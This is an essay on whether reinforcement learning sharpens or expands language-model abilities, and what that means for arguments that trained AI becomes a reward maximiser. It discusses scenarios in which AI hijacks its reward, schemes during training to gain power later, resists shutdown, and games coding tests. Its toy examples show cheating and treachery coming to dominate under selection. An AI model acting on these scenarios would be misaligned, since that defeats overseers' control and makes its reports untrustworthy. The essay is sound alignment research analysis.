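# Sharpening, expansion and the reward-maximiser model of trained AI

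## Limit arguments and how language models are trained

A limit argument predicts what a trained AI system will be like from what an ideal, unlimited optimiser of its training objective would be or do. The best-known examples concern reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that high-reward actions become more frequent. In these arguments, training is a search for whatever gets the most reward, so a system with enough training will act as a perfect reward maximiser would. A perfect reward maximiser might well seize control of the source of its reward, so the arguments matter to people who worry about advanced AI.

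Experiments on language models since 2025 have made this look less automatic. Many suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do more often what it could already do, while others report abilities that the model lacked before this training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the evidence as "sharply divided". How much the answer matters depends on what the limit arguments assume, and people often conflate three arguments that have different premises.

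### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes a language model as something that assigns probabilities to text. The model predicts the next token, or chunk of a word, from the tokens so far, and writes a whole answer by repeating this. In pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through a neural network and adjust its weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model, before any reinforcement learning, is called a base model.

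A base model's answers vary. Given the same maths problem a hundred times, it may write a hundred different solutions, three of them right. Reinforcement learning works on this spread. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward that the response earns. Training adjusts the weights so as to maximise expected reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

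which is the average reward over the training prompts and over the responses that the model gives to them.

Most of the recent dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), training on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RLVR to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. In the set-up described in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a verifier returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. J is then the model's accuracy on the training problems, as the verifier measures it. A response that exploits a flaw in the verifier also scores 1, which is a form of reward hacking, or getting reward in a way the designers did not intend. Some developers add a KL penalty, a term that penalises the model for moving its output distribution away from that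 of a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

In a simplified step of RLVR, the model samples a group of solutions to a problem, the verifier marks each one, and the update makes the correct ones more probable and the incorrect ones less so. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem on which every sample fails offers no successful reasoning to reinforce, and that these are the problems where the model most needs something new. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training samples 16 solutions per visit, it would take about 60,000 visits, on average, before the verifier marked one correct. This assumes the success rate stays fixed, but practice on easier problems can raise it, because the model uses the same weights for every problem.

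### The optimal-policy argument

The limit argument, in its most modest form, is that enough training yields a reward-maximising policy. This is a claim about behaviour only. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, and a reward-maximising policy earns the highest possible reward, whatever its motives, so a giant table of correct answers would qualify. Such a policy belongs to the argmax of J, the set of policies that score highest on J.

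The limit argument has no single author and stays close to the textbook statement of what reinforcement learning is for. It holds only if the network can represent a reward-maximising policy, training comes across high-reward behaviour often enough to reinforce it, the policy keeps improving instead of stalling at a merely decent level, and there is enough training.

Language models cannot explore as thoroughly as classical convergence theorems for simple learners assume. Those theorems require the learner to try every action in every situation over and over. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible responses of a thousand tokens, and no training run can try more than a tiny fraction of them. So if training gets close to the optimum, it must be because the model already concentrates its samples on promising responses, or because what it learns from some responses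 carries over to others.

Formal results can get round this, but they rely on idealised assumptions. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proves that, in the limit, an idealised learner collects at least as much reward as a human mentor. Nobody could build this learner, because the proof assumes that it gives some prior probability to the true description of its environment, which would require it to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The mentor also does the exploring, taking over for whole episodes whenever the learner expects to gain enough information from watching.

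### The reward-seeker argument

A stronger conclusion is that enough training yields a reward-seeker, a system that chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward and that would take over the source of its reward if it could. This is a claim about motive as well as behaviour. A program rewarded for winning at chess can collect every available reward by playing to win, without having any concept of reward. A reward-seeker would also win its games, but it would stay open to the possibility that something other than winning produces reward.

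The plan for building a general AI by reinforcement learning is to construct a reward signal, design an algorithm that learns to maximise it, and make sure that doing the intended task is the best way to get reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter warned that the last step fails once the agent can overpower the people who keep it from controlling the signal, because it can then give itself maximal reward for the rest of its existence. Hijacking the reward, they wrote, is "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". Their argument was about agents like AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect Bayesian reinforcement learner, which maximises reward by definition.

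Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, gave the argument a more careful footing. When designers send a large reward to indicate that the world is in a good state, the agent has to work out what the reward was for. It may conclude that the sending of the reward was itself the good thing, and no observation can refute that. An agent that takes the possibility seriously has an incentive to intervene in how its reward arrives. Cohen's later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, restates and defends the paper's six assumptions, which in plainer words are these:

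1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal, as opposed to the thing the signal stands for.
4. Experiments that would tell those two hypotheses apart are possible and cheap.
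5. Whatever no conceivable theoretical argument rules out is probably achievable, for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The agent must also plan over the long term. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue that their own learner is harmless because its objective covers only reward within the current episode and it stays in a sealed room until the episode ends.

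For language models, the dispute begins before most of the list, with whether training produces something that deliberates about reward at all. Critics argue that reward builds habits of thought and action into a system and need not become the system's goal. Cohen's essay replies with the example of an agent trained on a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one fifty times. To do well, the agent has to use its score to work out what earns points, and then pursue that. The essay argues that a system that had learned this strategy would try it elsewhere and find that it works there too. The claim about the games seems right. The claim that the strategy would spread to other settings is a conjecture about generalisation, and the argument depends heavily on it, since the essay grants that an agent could be superhuman at a fixed game like chess without ever pursuing reward.

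High reward also doesn't show that a model is seeking reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as a process that gives influence to whichever motivations produce rewarded behaviour, and describes quite different motivations that could all do as well as possible. A model could seek reward itself, have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well in training to gain influence later, or have a patchwork of narrow drives that happen to add up to the right behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no extra instrumental reasoning. This is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but it is far from proof. As *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending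 on the motive behind it.

Cohen also concedes in the essay that training an agent to stay close to an imitation of humans might accidentally violate the assumption about rational learning. Developers already train this way for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a KL penalty that keeps a language model close to a model of human text does roughly this. Cohen expects it to become much less useful once reinforcement learning is generally superhuman.

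### The program-search argument

The remaining argument starts from Cotra's description of machine learning, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, as "searching over computer programs". To get a good noughts-and-crosses player without knowing how to play, one could list every possible strategy, play them all against one another, and keep the winner. Deep learning replaces the list with a neural network, in which each setting of the weights amounts to a different program. It replaces exhaustive search with gradient descent, which starts from some setting and repeatedly calculates and makes small changes to the weights that would improve the score. Because gradient descent is a local search, it isn't guaranteed to find the highest-scoring program, as exhaustive search is.

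If training is a search over programs, one way to predict its outcome is to ask which program an ideal search would return. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explored one possible answer, a program that is itself an optimiser. An optimiser, in their sense, is a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though someone optimised it to keep water in the bottle. A neural network might similarly be just a bundle of well-tuned rules, or it might run a search of its own. They call a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser, and the training process that produced it the base optimiser (a different use of "base" from "base model").

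Why would training favour a searcher over a bundle of rules? One reason is diversity of tasks, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. Let P be the total optimisation that training can apply, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose there are N kinds of task that each need a separate policy, and that building a program able to do x bits of its own searching costs f(x). The optimisation that reaches each task is then

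$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 bits and a program capable of 20 bits of search uses 400 of them. With 10 kinds of task, pure rules get 100 bits per kind, while the searcher gets 60 from the remaining 600 bits and 20 from search, for a total of 80. With 100 kinds, rules get 10 and the searcher gets 6 + 20 = 26. The searcher does better when there are many kinds of task because training is divided among all of them, whereas the program can apply its full search to whichever task it is doing.

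Simplicity is another reason. A general maze-solving procedure has a shorter description than a list of every turn in a long maze, so a training process biased toward simple programs might find the general procedure even if it only ever saw one maze. This could happen only if the network is big enough to hold such a program and training can reach it from its starting point by a path of nearly continuous improvement. Hubinger and colleagues say they do not know how strongly realistic training selects for mesa-optimisers, and they expect pressure to compute quickly to select against them.

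The searcher's goal is a separate question. In the program-search example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. Training cannot distinguish a program that seeks doors from one that seeks red things, but the two would behave differently in a new maze with blue doors. The program-search argument can therefore produce a system with a goal of its own that only resembled reward during training. This conflicts with the reward-seeker argument about the goal, although both predict a system that capably pursues something its designers did not intend.

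### Sharpening, expansion and what they could change

Sharpening, also called reweighting, is training that increases the frequency of outputs the base model already produces within a practical number of samples. Expansion is training that makes the model reliably produce outputs that the base model does not produce within any practical number of samples. Both definitions need the word "practical" because a language model gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability. Given enough samples, even a network with random weights would write a correct proof of a hard theorem.

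Researchers usually look for the difference with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independently right with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 tries about 92% of the time. Training that raises this success rate, p, from 1% to 80% makes a big difference to a user who asks once, but it is still sharpening. If p had started at one in 100,000, 256 tries would have succeeded about 0.3% of the time, and the same training would look like expansion. With a million tries, however, the base model would almost certainly have found the answer. Whether training looks like sharpening or expansion therefore depends on the number of tries, k, so a claim about "new" abilities based on one value of k may not hold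 at a larger one.

When results are averaged over many problems, the ranking of the two models can also reverse as the number of tries increases. For example, suppose a base model solves every problem in a set 5% of the time, and a trained one solves half of them 90% of the time and the rest never. With one try per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 256 tries, the base model solves practically every problem, while the trained one still solves only half. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reported curves that cross in this way, though *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. No one disputes that the starting model matters. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) argues that RLVR is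 unlikely to draw advanced reasoning out of every model, and gives GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the extreme case.

Sharpening bears directly on the optimal-policy argument, because we would expect to see it if the exploration premise fails. If training only ever reinforces a model's own samples, the model may end up reliably doing the best of what it could already do, which could be far from the argmax of J.

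The reward-seeker argument can hold even if training only sharpens what the base model already does. Sharpening will not introduce reasoning about how to earn reward if the base model never produces it. But base models are trained on a great deal of human writing, some of it about AI systems that pursue reward. If such reasoning appears in even a small share of samples and increases reward, sharpening would make it common.

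The result of a program search depends on where it begins and how far it goes. Cotra's simplest version of local search begins from a random program. Reinforcement learning on a language model begins from a program that pretraining has already shaped, and *RL's Razor* reports that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favours those closest to the starting model. This is a reason to expect a lightly edited imitator of human text, whatever an ideal search would return. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that, outside the training distribution, further reinforcement learning outweighed the dispositions that an earlier stage of training had tried to instil. Pretraining is also a search over programs, for good predictors of text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people, who often act as optimisers,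 may require machinery that a network could reuse for optimising. If so, a mesa-optimiser could exist before reinforcement learning begins, and sharpening would only bring it out.

On Cotra's account, a model that only imitates people would not reach insights qualitatively different from theirs, though it might work faster and in many copies. Training on what actually works could, on the same account, discover strategies that no human would have thought of or recognised as good. RLVR trains a model on what works after it has learned to imitate people, and the dispute over expansion is about whether this produces new capabilities.

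The evidence so far leaves open three answers to how sharpening affects the limit arguments. If reinforcement learning can do little more than choose among behaviours the base model already has, sharpening undermines the arguments, because an ideal optimiser is then a poor guide to the trained model. If the resemblance to the base model fades as training increases, sharpening only delays what the arguments predict. The LessWrong post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* expects this, suggesting that weak reinforcement learning may look like picking among ready-made characters, while strong reinforcement learning pushes toward whatever earns reward. If the arguments depend only on training selecting for the rewarded behaviour, and not on where that behaviour came from, sharpening does not affect them.

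## The case that reweighting undercuts the reward-maximiser model

The case against treating trained AI systems as reward maximisers predates the experiments on sharpening. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) is its best-known statement. Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, had once held the view he criticises. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A reward optimizer is close to a reward-seeker, but Turner defines it only by the agent's choices, so an agent could qualify without representing reward internally.

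The essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards its actions earn, without building a separate model of their consequences. Developers mostly do RLVR with methods of this kind.

### Reward as reinforcement

After a model gives response y to prompt x, the basic policy-gradient update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

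Here θ is the network's weights, η is the step size, and A is the advantage, which is how much better the response scored than expected. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make y more probable. Reward affects only A, which sets how far the weights move and whether y becomes more or less likely, and nothing in the formula requires the network to think about reward. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) describes reward as, roughly, a control on the learning rate for each piece of data.

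Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the shop is nearby" or "seeing friends will be fun". None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought too, and enough repetition might produce someone who acts for the sake of reward. So a reward-seeker arises most directly when an agent already has reward-seeking thoughts, acts on them, and gets reward for it.

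Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but later corrected this because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. Turner now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, which is more compatible with training creating something new.

A clever agent might still discover the reward signal later and decide to take it over. Turner considers a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot works out what the button does, training will already have made it care about putting rubbish away. It then has a reason not to press the button itself, because it can foresee that doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is.

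Turner points out that the theorems that say reinforcement learning converges to an optimal policy require such thorough exploration that a robot attempting it would soon destroy itself. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, its value eventually reaches the agent's current state, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner notes that people don't have to become addicts in this way. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but he doesn't think AIXI is the limit of any real training process.

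Turner argues that even if training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, whatever the mechanism, those agents need not optimise for reward. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. In 2024 he criticised others for reasoning from evolution to machine learning without showing that the two work alike. His own use of evolution is safer because a single counterexample refutes the general rule that selecting for X produces something that optimises for X.

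He adds that, as in the example of the red doors, selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it, such as finishing the task. This argument holds only while reward and finishing the task go together. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that they rarely match perfectly, and that where they differ, a policy that picks actions for their expected reward will earn more reward than one that tries to do the task. Gradient descent should then favour the reward-seeking policy over time. To answer this objection, Turner needs some reason to think that training won't find such a policy.

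### What sharpening adds

Sharpening could supply that reason, although Turner's argument doesn't depend on it and would apply equally to a robot trained from scratch. If RLVR only sharpens, the trained model's behaviour depends on what the base model already did and how much reward each kind of behaviour earned. The program that would earn the most reward of all possible programs doesn't influence the result, because training never samples from it.

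Turner also suspects that networks learn most easily by extending behaviour they already have. For example, someone who runs away from wolves can learn from one frightening bear to run away from large furry animals in general. If so, training a pretrained model on new rewards is more likely to extend its existing habits than to produce a wholly new way of choosing actions.

But this protects against behaviour that is absent from the base model, and does little to stop rare behaviour from becoming common. Suppose a base model works honestly on 98% of its attempts at coding tasks, and half of those attempts pass the tests. On the other 2% it exploits a flaw in the tests, and 90% of those attempts pass. Developers keep the attempts that pass, train the model to produce honest and cheating attempts in the same proportions as the ones they kept, and repeat. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating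 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The odds start at 1 to 49, so cheating is more common than honest work after seven rounds. If the base model had never cheated, idealised reweighting would have kept cheating at zero in every round.

So the position is strongest for kinds of behaviour that a model wouldn't try however much human text it was trained on. These may include a working plan to overpower its developers, but they almost certainly don't include wanting a high score.

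### Counting possible programs

The program-search argument depends on what an ideal search over programs would return, and one common way to predict this is to count the programs of each kind that get high reward. Joe Carlsmith sets out such a counting argument in a report on scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later, for the sake of some goal the designers didn't intend. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas a model that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers among the programs that get high reward and, other things equal, we should expect training to find one.

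Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything general. Their example is a network that learns to add two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, which gives 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function picked at random from all those that give the right answers on the training problems would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 tries. By the counting argument, the network should therefore fail on nearly every problem it hasn't seen, but networks trained on this task do generalise.

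Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates the classic difficulty with this rule using random chords of a circle, which can be picked in several ways that give different probabilities. The post accepts that ignorance should still leave us uncertain about what goals an AI will have.

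This concession is close to Carlsmith's own reply. He says that his preferred version of the argument is hazy and not very rigorous, but that it is a reasonable response to not knowing what training favours. If Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know nothing about his tastes, we should give a lot of weight to Chinese. Learning that he recently chose golf over the town's thousand cinemas shouldn't change that weight much. Similarly, Carlsmith argues, the fact that networks generalise counts against scheming only if someone can name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but he worries that it might favour schemers, although he thinks simplicity arguments are weak too.

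Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper on mesa-optimisers, defended counting differently. He agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said his own arguments had always counted parameter settings or programs. One can write many programs that draw the same straight line by adding irrelevant code to the simplest version. A proper count therefore needn't predict that networks memorise. Turner replies in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that, as Hubinger agrees, nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do this count.

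Belrose and Pope seem right that counting functions is a bad guide to what training finds. But "no evidence" is too strong for Carlsmith's version of the counting argument, in which he argues only for substantial uncertainty. Sharpening may offer the property he wants, because if training favours programs near the pretrained model, we should count only those. Whether any of them are schemers then depends on what pretrained models are like, which counting can't settle. Carlsmith also has arguments that take account of the path training follows. In one, training pushes the model's goal toward the nearest one that earns maximal reward, which could be a schemer's goal.

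### Whether training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a bias toward simplicity could favour a program that runs its own search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that this argument accounts for a program's length but not for the computation needed to run it. Bogosort, for example, is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow because it shuffles a list at random until the list happens to be in order.

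Human programmers like short programs because they want to save their own time. Gradient descent works with a network of fixed size, which the essay illustrates with 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search uses some of this capacity on candidates it then discards, when the network could have used it for better rules. The essay concludes that training is more likely to produce a loose collection of heuristics than a search, except in settings with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that are different every time.

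The essay uses "search" to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best one, so its conclusion is narrower than it sounds. It grants that a network could still be goal-directed in the way a thermostat is. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the arguments about mesa-optimisers need only a general ability to solve problems. People solve problems mostly by using subproblems and analogies, and evaluate very few complete solutions. Fixed computation is a much weaker objection to search in this wider sense.

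The limit is also looser for language models that reason at length. The computation per token is fixed, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering uses it 10,000 times, and can propose, check and discard candidates in its text. RLVR will reinforce this kind of search whenever it leads to more correct answers. Human text already contains plenty of backtracking, so sharpening alone could make a model good at searching.

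### What theorems about optimal policies leave out

Limit arguments about power-seeking also have a mathematical version. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that, for most reward functions, optimal policies tend to keep their options open. For example, an agent that cares about the long run might have to choose between shutdown, a single state it can never leave, and a room with two states that it can stay in or move between. If the rewards for the three states are random, the best state will be in the room two times out of three, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

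Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected, harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. With nine such states against the room's two, the best state is in Dreamland nine times out of eleven, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, but then the number of states no longer predicts what agents do. Without that reply, the defender has to accept that agents would enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless.

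Thorstad also objects that the theorem ignores how designers choose reward functions. Most rearrangements of a reward function lead to bad behaviour, but this is worrying only if designers are likely to end up with one of the bad ones, which needs a separate argument. Even for a fixed reward function, the theorem describes the optimal policy, whereas a trained network may have learned quite different internal goals. Turner is harsher about his own work, writing in 2024 that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into theorems about power-seeking.

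Thorstad's criticism weakens one step in the limit argument, the inference from what is optimal for most rewards to what a trained system will probably do. But none of this shows that trained systems won't seek power. Thorstad claims only that the theorems give little direct support to the view that they will, and he leaves open whether less formal arguments support it.

### Imitation and the amount of optimisation

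Michael Cohen is a more surprising supporter of part of this argument, since his work supplies much of the case that reward maximisers are deadly. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a very advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very badly, and training pushes it to imitate them well.

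They answer six arguments to the contrary, which they restate as follows:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that accurate prediction needs some part of the system to direct its attention toward a goal, and that this part would seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever affected a computation, so the simplest view it could take of its own actions leaves out the outside world.
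- Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will slip in harmful errors later. The reply is that there is a simpler explanation of the data that leaves the beings out. (Christiano considers his argument possibly correct, not likely.)
- David Krueger's argument from 2019 is that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that nobody has ever taken over the world just to make sure of X, so the data easily distinguish the two.
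- Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story has a model decide that it is the superintelligence in a story, and act accordingly. But a human author can only describe a takeover, and an imitation of that author wouldn't contain a plan that works.
- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate people's planning must contain a planner, which could pursue ends of its own. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner only outputs a list of steps, and nothing in the imitator carries them out.
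- In the deceptive alignment argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from Hubinger and colleagues, a hidden agent imitates people during training so that it survives until deployment. They reply that during training this agent does nothing useful except approve the imitation. A constant "yes" would do that equally well, so gradient descent should wear the agent away.

The reply about deceptive alignment depends on how the network is built, and Cohen and Hutter say it isn't conclusive. The reply about planners seems right for a pure imitator, but it is less reassuring about later reinforcement learning, which could connect the planner's output to the model's actions if doing so increased reward.

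Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They want regulators to restrict the planners and treat imitators more lightly. On this view, the danger depends on how much developers optimise an imitator for results. If reinforcement learning only lightly reweights an imitator, much of the argument that imitators are safer should still apply to the trained model.

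However, small amounts of reweighting can add up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and at each step the base model would choose evenly among 100 options, but training teaches it to pick the best one. The base model would make each of these choices 1% of the time, so each step taken alone is sharpening. But it would produce the whole sequence only once in 10^100 attempts, and by that measure the training is expansion. No single step would look inhuman, but the result could be far more effective than anything a human has done. A KL penalty can keep the model closer to the base model, though a theorem of Cohen's suggests that this constraint may be weaker than it appears.

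### How far present training fits the argument

*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* limits its claims to pretraining followed by light RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people's judgements of the model's answers determine the reward. Turner excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. A commenter asked about training powerful AIs for an extremely long time on rewards for outcomes, until they learn to pursue goals in a wide variety of circumstances. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea" and added, "You train for agency, you might well get agency". He thought such training was more dangerous than pretraining, though not obviously doomed.

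RLVR rewards outcomes by design. Developers now apply it to long, multi-step tasks that involve tools, and they have been using more computing power for it. The leading reasoning models therefore no longer fit "pretraining plus light RLHF" very well, so one can't quote the 2024 essay as reassurance about them. The 2022 essay has no such restriction, but in it Turner said he had not yet tried to analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

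He later returned to this gap in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, where he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. At that time he thought reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, when an agent knows nothing about reward. He no longer endorses this argument, because language models already understand what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen thoughts about it. He also suspects that models have learned from their training text that clever AIs seek reward, and may come to behave that way. Finally, he thinks it would be fairly easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward.

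*When is reward ever the optimization target* cites Gwern's earlier, related objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. He says that even a model-free method can train a network that plans with a model of the world, and that a language model has already learned to imitate people who plan. If he is right, limiting the claim to model-free methods protects Turner's argument less than it seems to.

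Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. He thinks recent models that cheat, for example by hard-coding the answers to tests, are finding unintended solutions to the task, which he distinguishes from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. To count against his prediction, a system would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across diverse settings, without anyone having told or trained it to maximise reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. He makes a separate prediction about whether this could happen without the model having picked up the idea from text about AI.

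This prediction is precise, but a model could game every test it met and still be consistent with it, as long as the model never touched the reward signal. Such a model could still be dangerous. A commenter on Turner's essay makes a similar point about o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The commenter thinks that o3 in some sense wants to "solve the task", by a standard closer to what earns reward than to what its users intend, but that it probably wouldn't tamper with its own reward circuitry if it could. The commenter expects that, if the trend from GPT-3 to o3 continues, reinforcement learning will become unsafe for reasons similar to those that make a pure reward optimiser unsafe.

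## The case that reweighting only delays the reward maximiser

Someone can accept that today's reinforcement learning mostly sharpens and still expect something like a reward maximiser later. One argument is that as developers apply more reinforcement learning to language models, it will dilute what the models learned from human text until little of the imitator remains. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues instead that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, can't come from imitating people, so whatever system gets there will choose its actions in another way. The dilution argument is a prediction about the models that developers are training now, whereas Byrnes could be right even if those models never become dangerous.

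### Heavier training on language models

The LessWrong post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* illustrates the dilution argument with a model that has learned to predict three people: rude Larry, polite Bob and honest Alice. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers moves the model toward Bob and Alice, though it could still write like Larry. Light reinforcement learning may have a similar effect, but heavy reinforcement learning can also favour strategies that none of the three would have used.

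The post's main evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Under enough reinforcement learning, this text can become harder for people to read and a less faithful guide to how the model reached its answer. If training only chose among human characters, the reasoning should stay recognisably human. The change is therefore a good reason to doubt that training only chooses among characters, but it is weaker evidence about what the model aims for, since a model could reason in a private shorthand and keep the same aims. The post also leaves open how much training it takes to get from one regime to the other, and how to measure this.

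*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* suggests why heavier training might change aims too. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so it strengthens the kinds of reasoning that achieve them well. In a capable model, such reasoning tends to lead to plans to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because these help with almost any goal.

A LessWrong commenter fears that developers have already moved from the safer regime to the more dangerous one. The commenter thinks that if we could add the internets of a thousand alternate Earths to the pretraining data, a base model with a little selection for a morally serious character would keep getting better at moral reasoning, because human text contains the structure of that reasoning as well as what people value. Scaling up reinforcement learning instead pushes the model toward the narrow range of things that trainers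 can reward in bulk, and toward the hacks that earn those rewards. On this view, developers have given up a way of scaling that might have produced aligned models by default for one that is closer to what the classical arguments for doom describe. The commenter's optimism about pretraining is a guess. More text might mainly make a model better at predicting all sorts of writers, including malicious ones, and the outcome would then depend heavily on the selection for character.

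### How much pretraining contributes

Byrnes tried to estimate roughly how much pretraining contributes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He guesses that a model's chance of correctly producing a difficult proof on request might be 10^-50 with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after RLVR. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits and all later training about 8. Byrnes puts the share of imitation at 99%, while his made-up figures give 95%, but the difference hardly affects his point. He adds that later training probably changes the weights much less than pretraining does, because RLVR uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and makes relatively few updates.

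However, a small share of the bits can change a model's character a lot. In the earlier coding-test example, the model went from cheating on 2% of attempts to cheating on more than half, which takes fewer than five bits. Pretraining could therefore supply nearly all of a model's ability while reinforcement learning determines whether the model uses that ability honestly.

Byrnes makes a version of this argument in *Foom & Doom 2*. He divides a model's behaviour into three kinds: sincere niceness, treacherous niceness that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and incoherent or grumpy behaviour. He thinks that pretraining produces much more sincere niceness than treacherous niceness, because most people who act kindly in human text aren't waiting to betray someone. Training on human feedback removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behaviour, but it can't tell the two kinds of niceness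 apart, so the ratio between them stays the same. RLVR then selects for success at tasks by any means, which Byrnes expects to favour treachery. He describes an exchange rate between the competence developers gain and how much the ratio worsens.

A toy calculation shows why reweighting would only delay the reward maximiser. Suppose sincere niceness starts out 20 times as common as treacherous niceness, and each round of training raises the ratio of treacherous to sincere niceness by 10%. Treacherous niceness would be more common after 32 rounds. If sincere niceness started out 400 times as common, this would take 63 rounds. Making pretraining 20 times safer only doubles the time, because the 10% increases compound.

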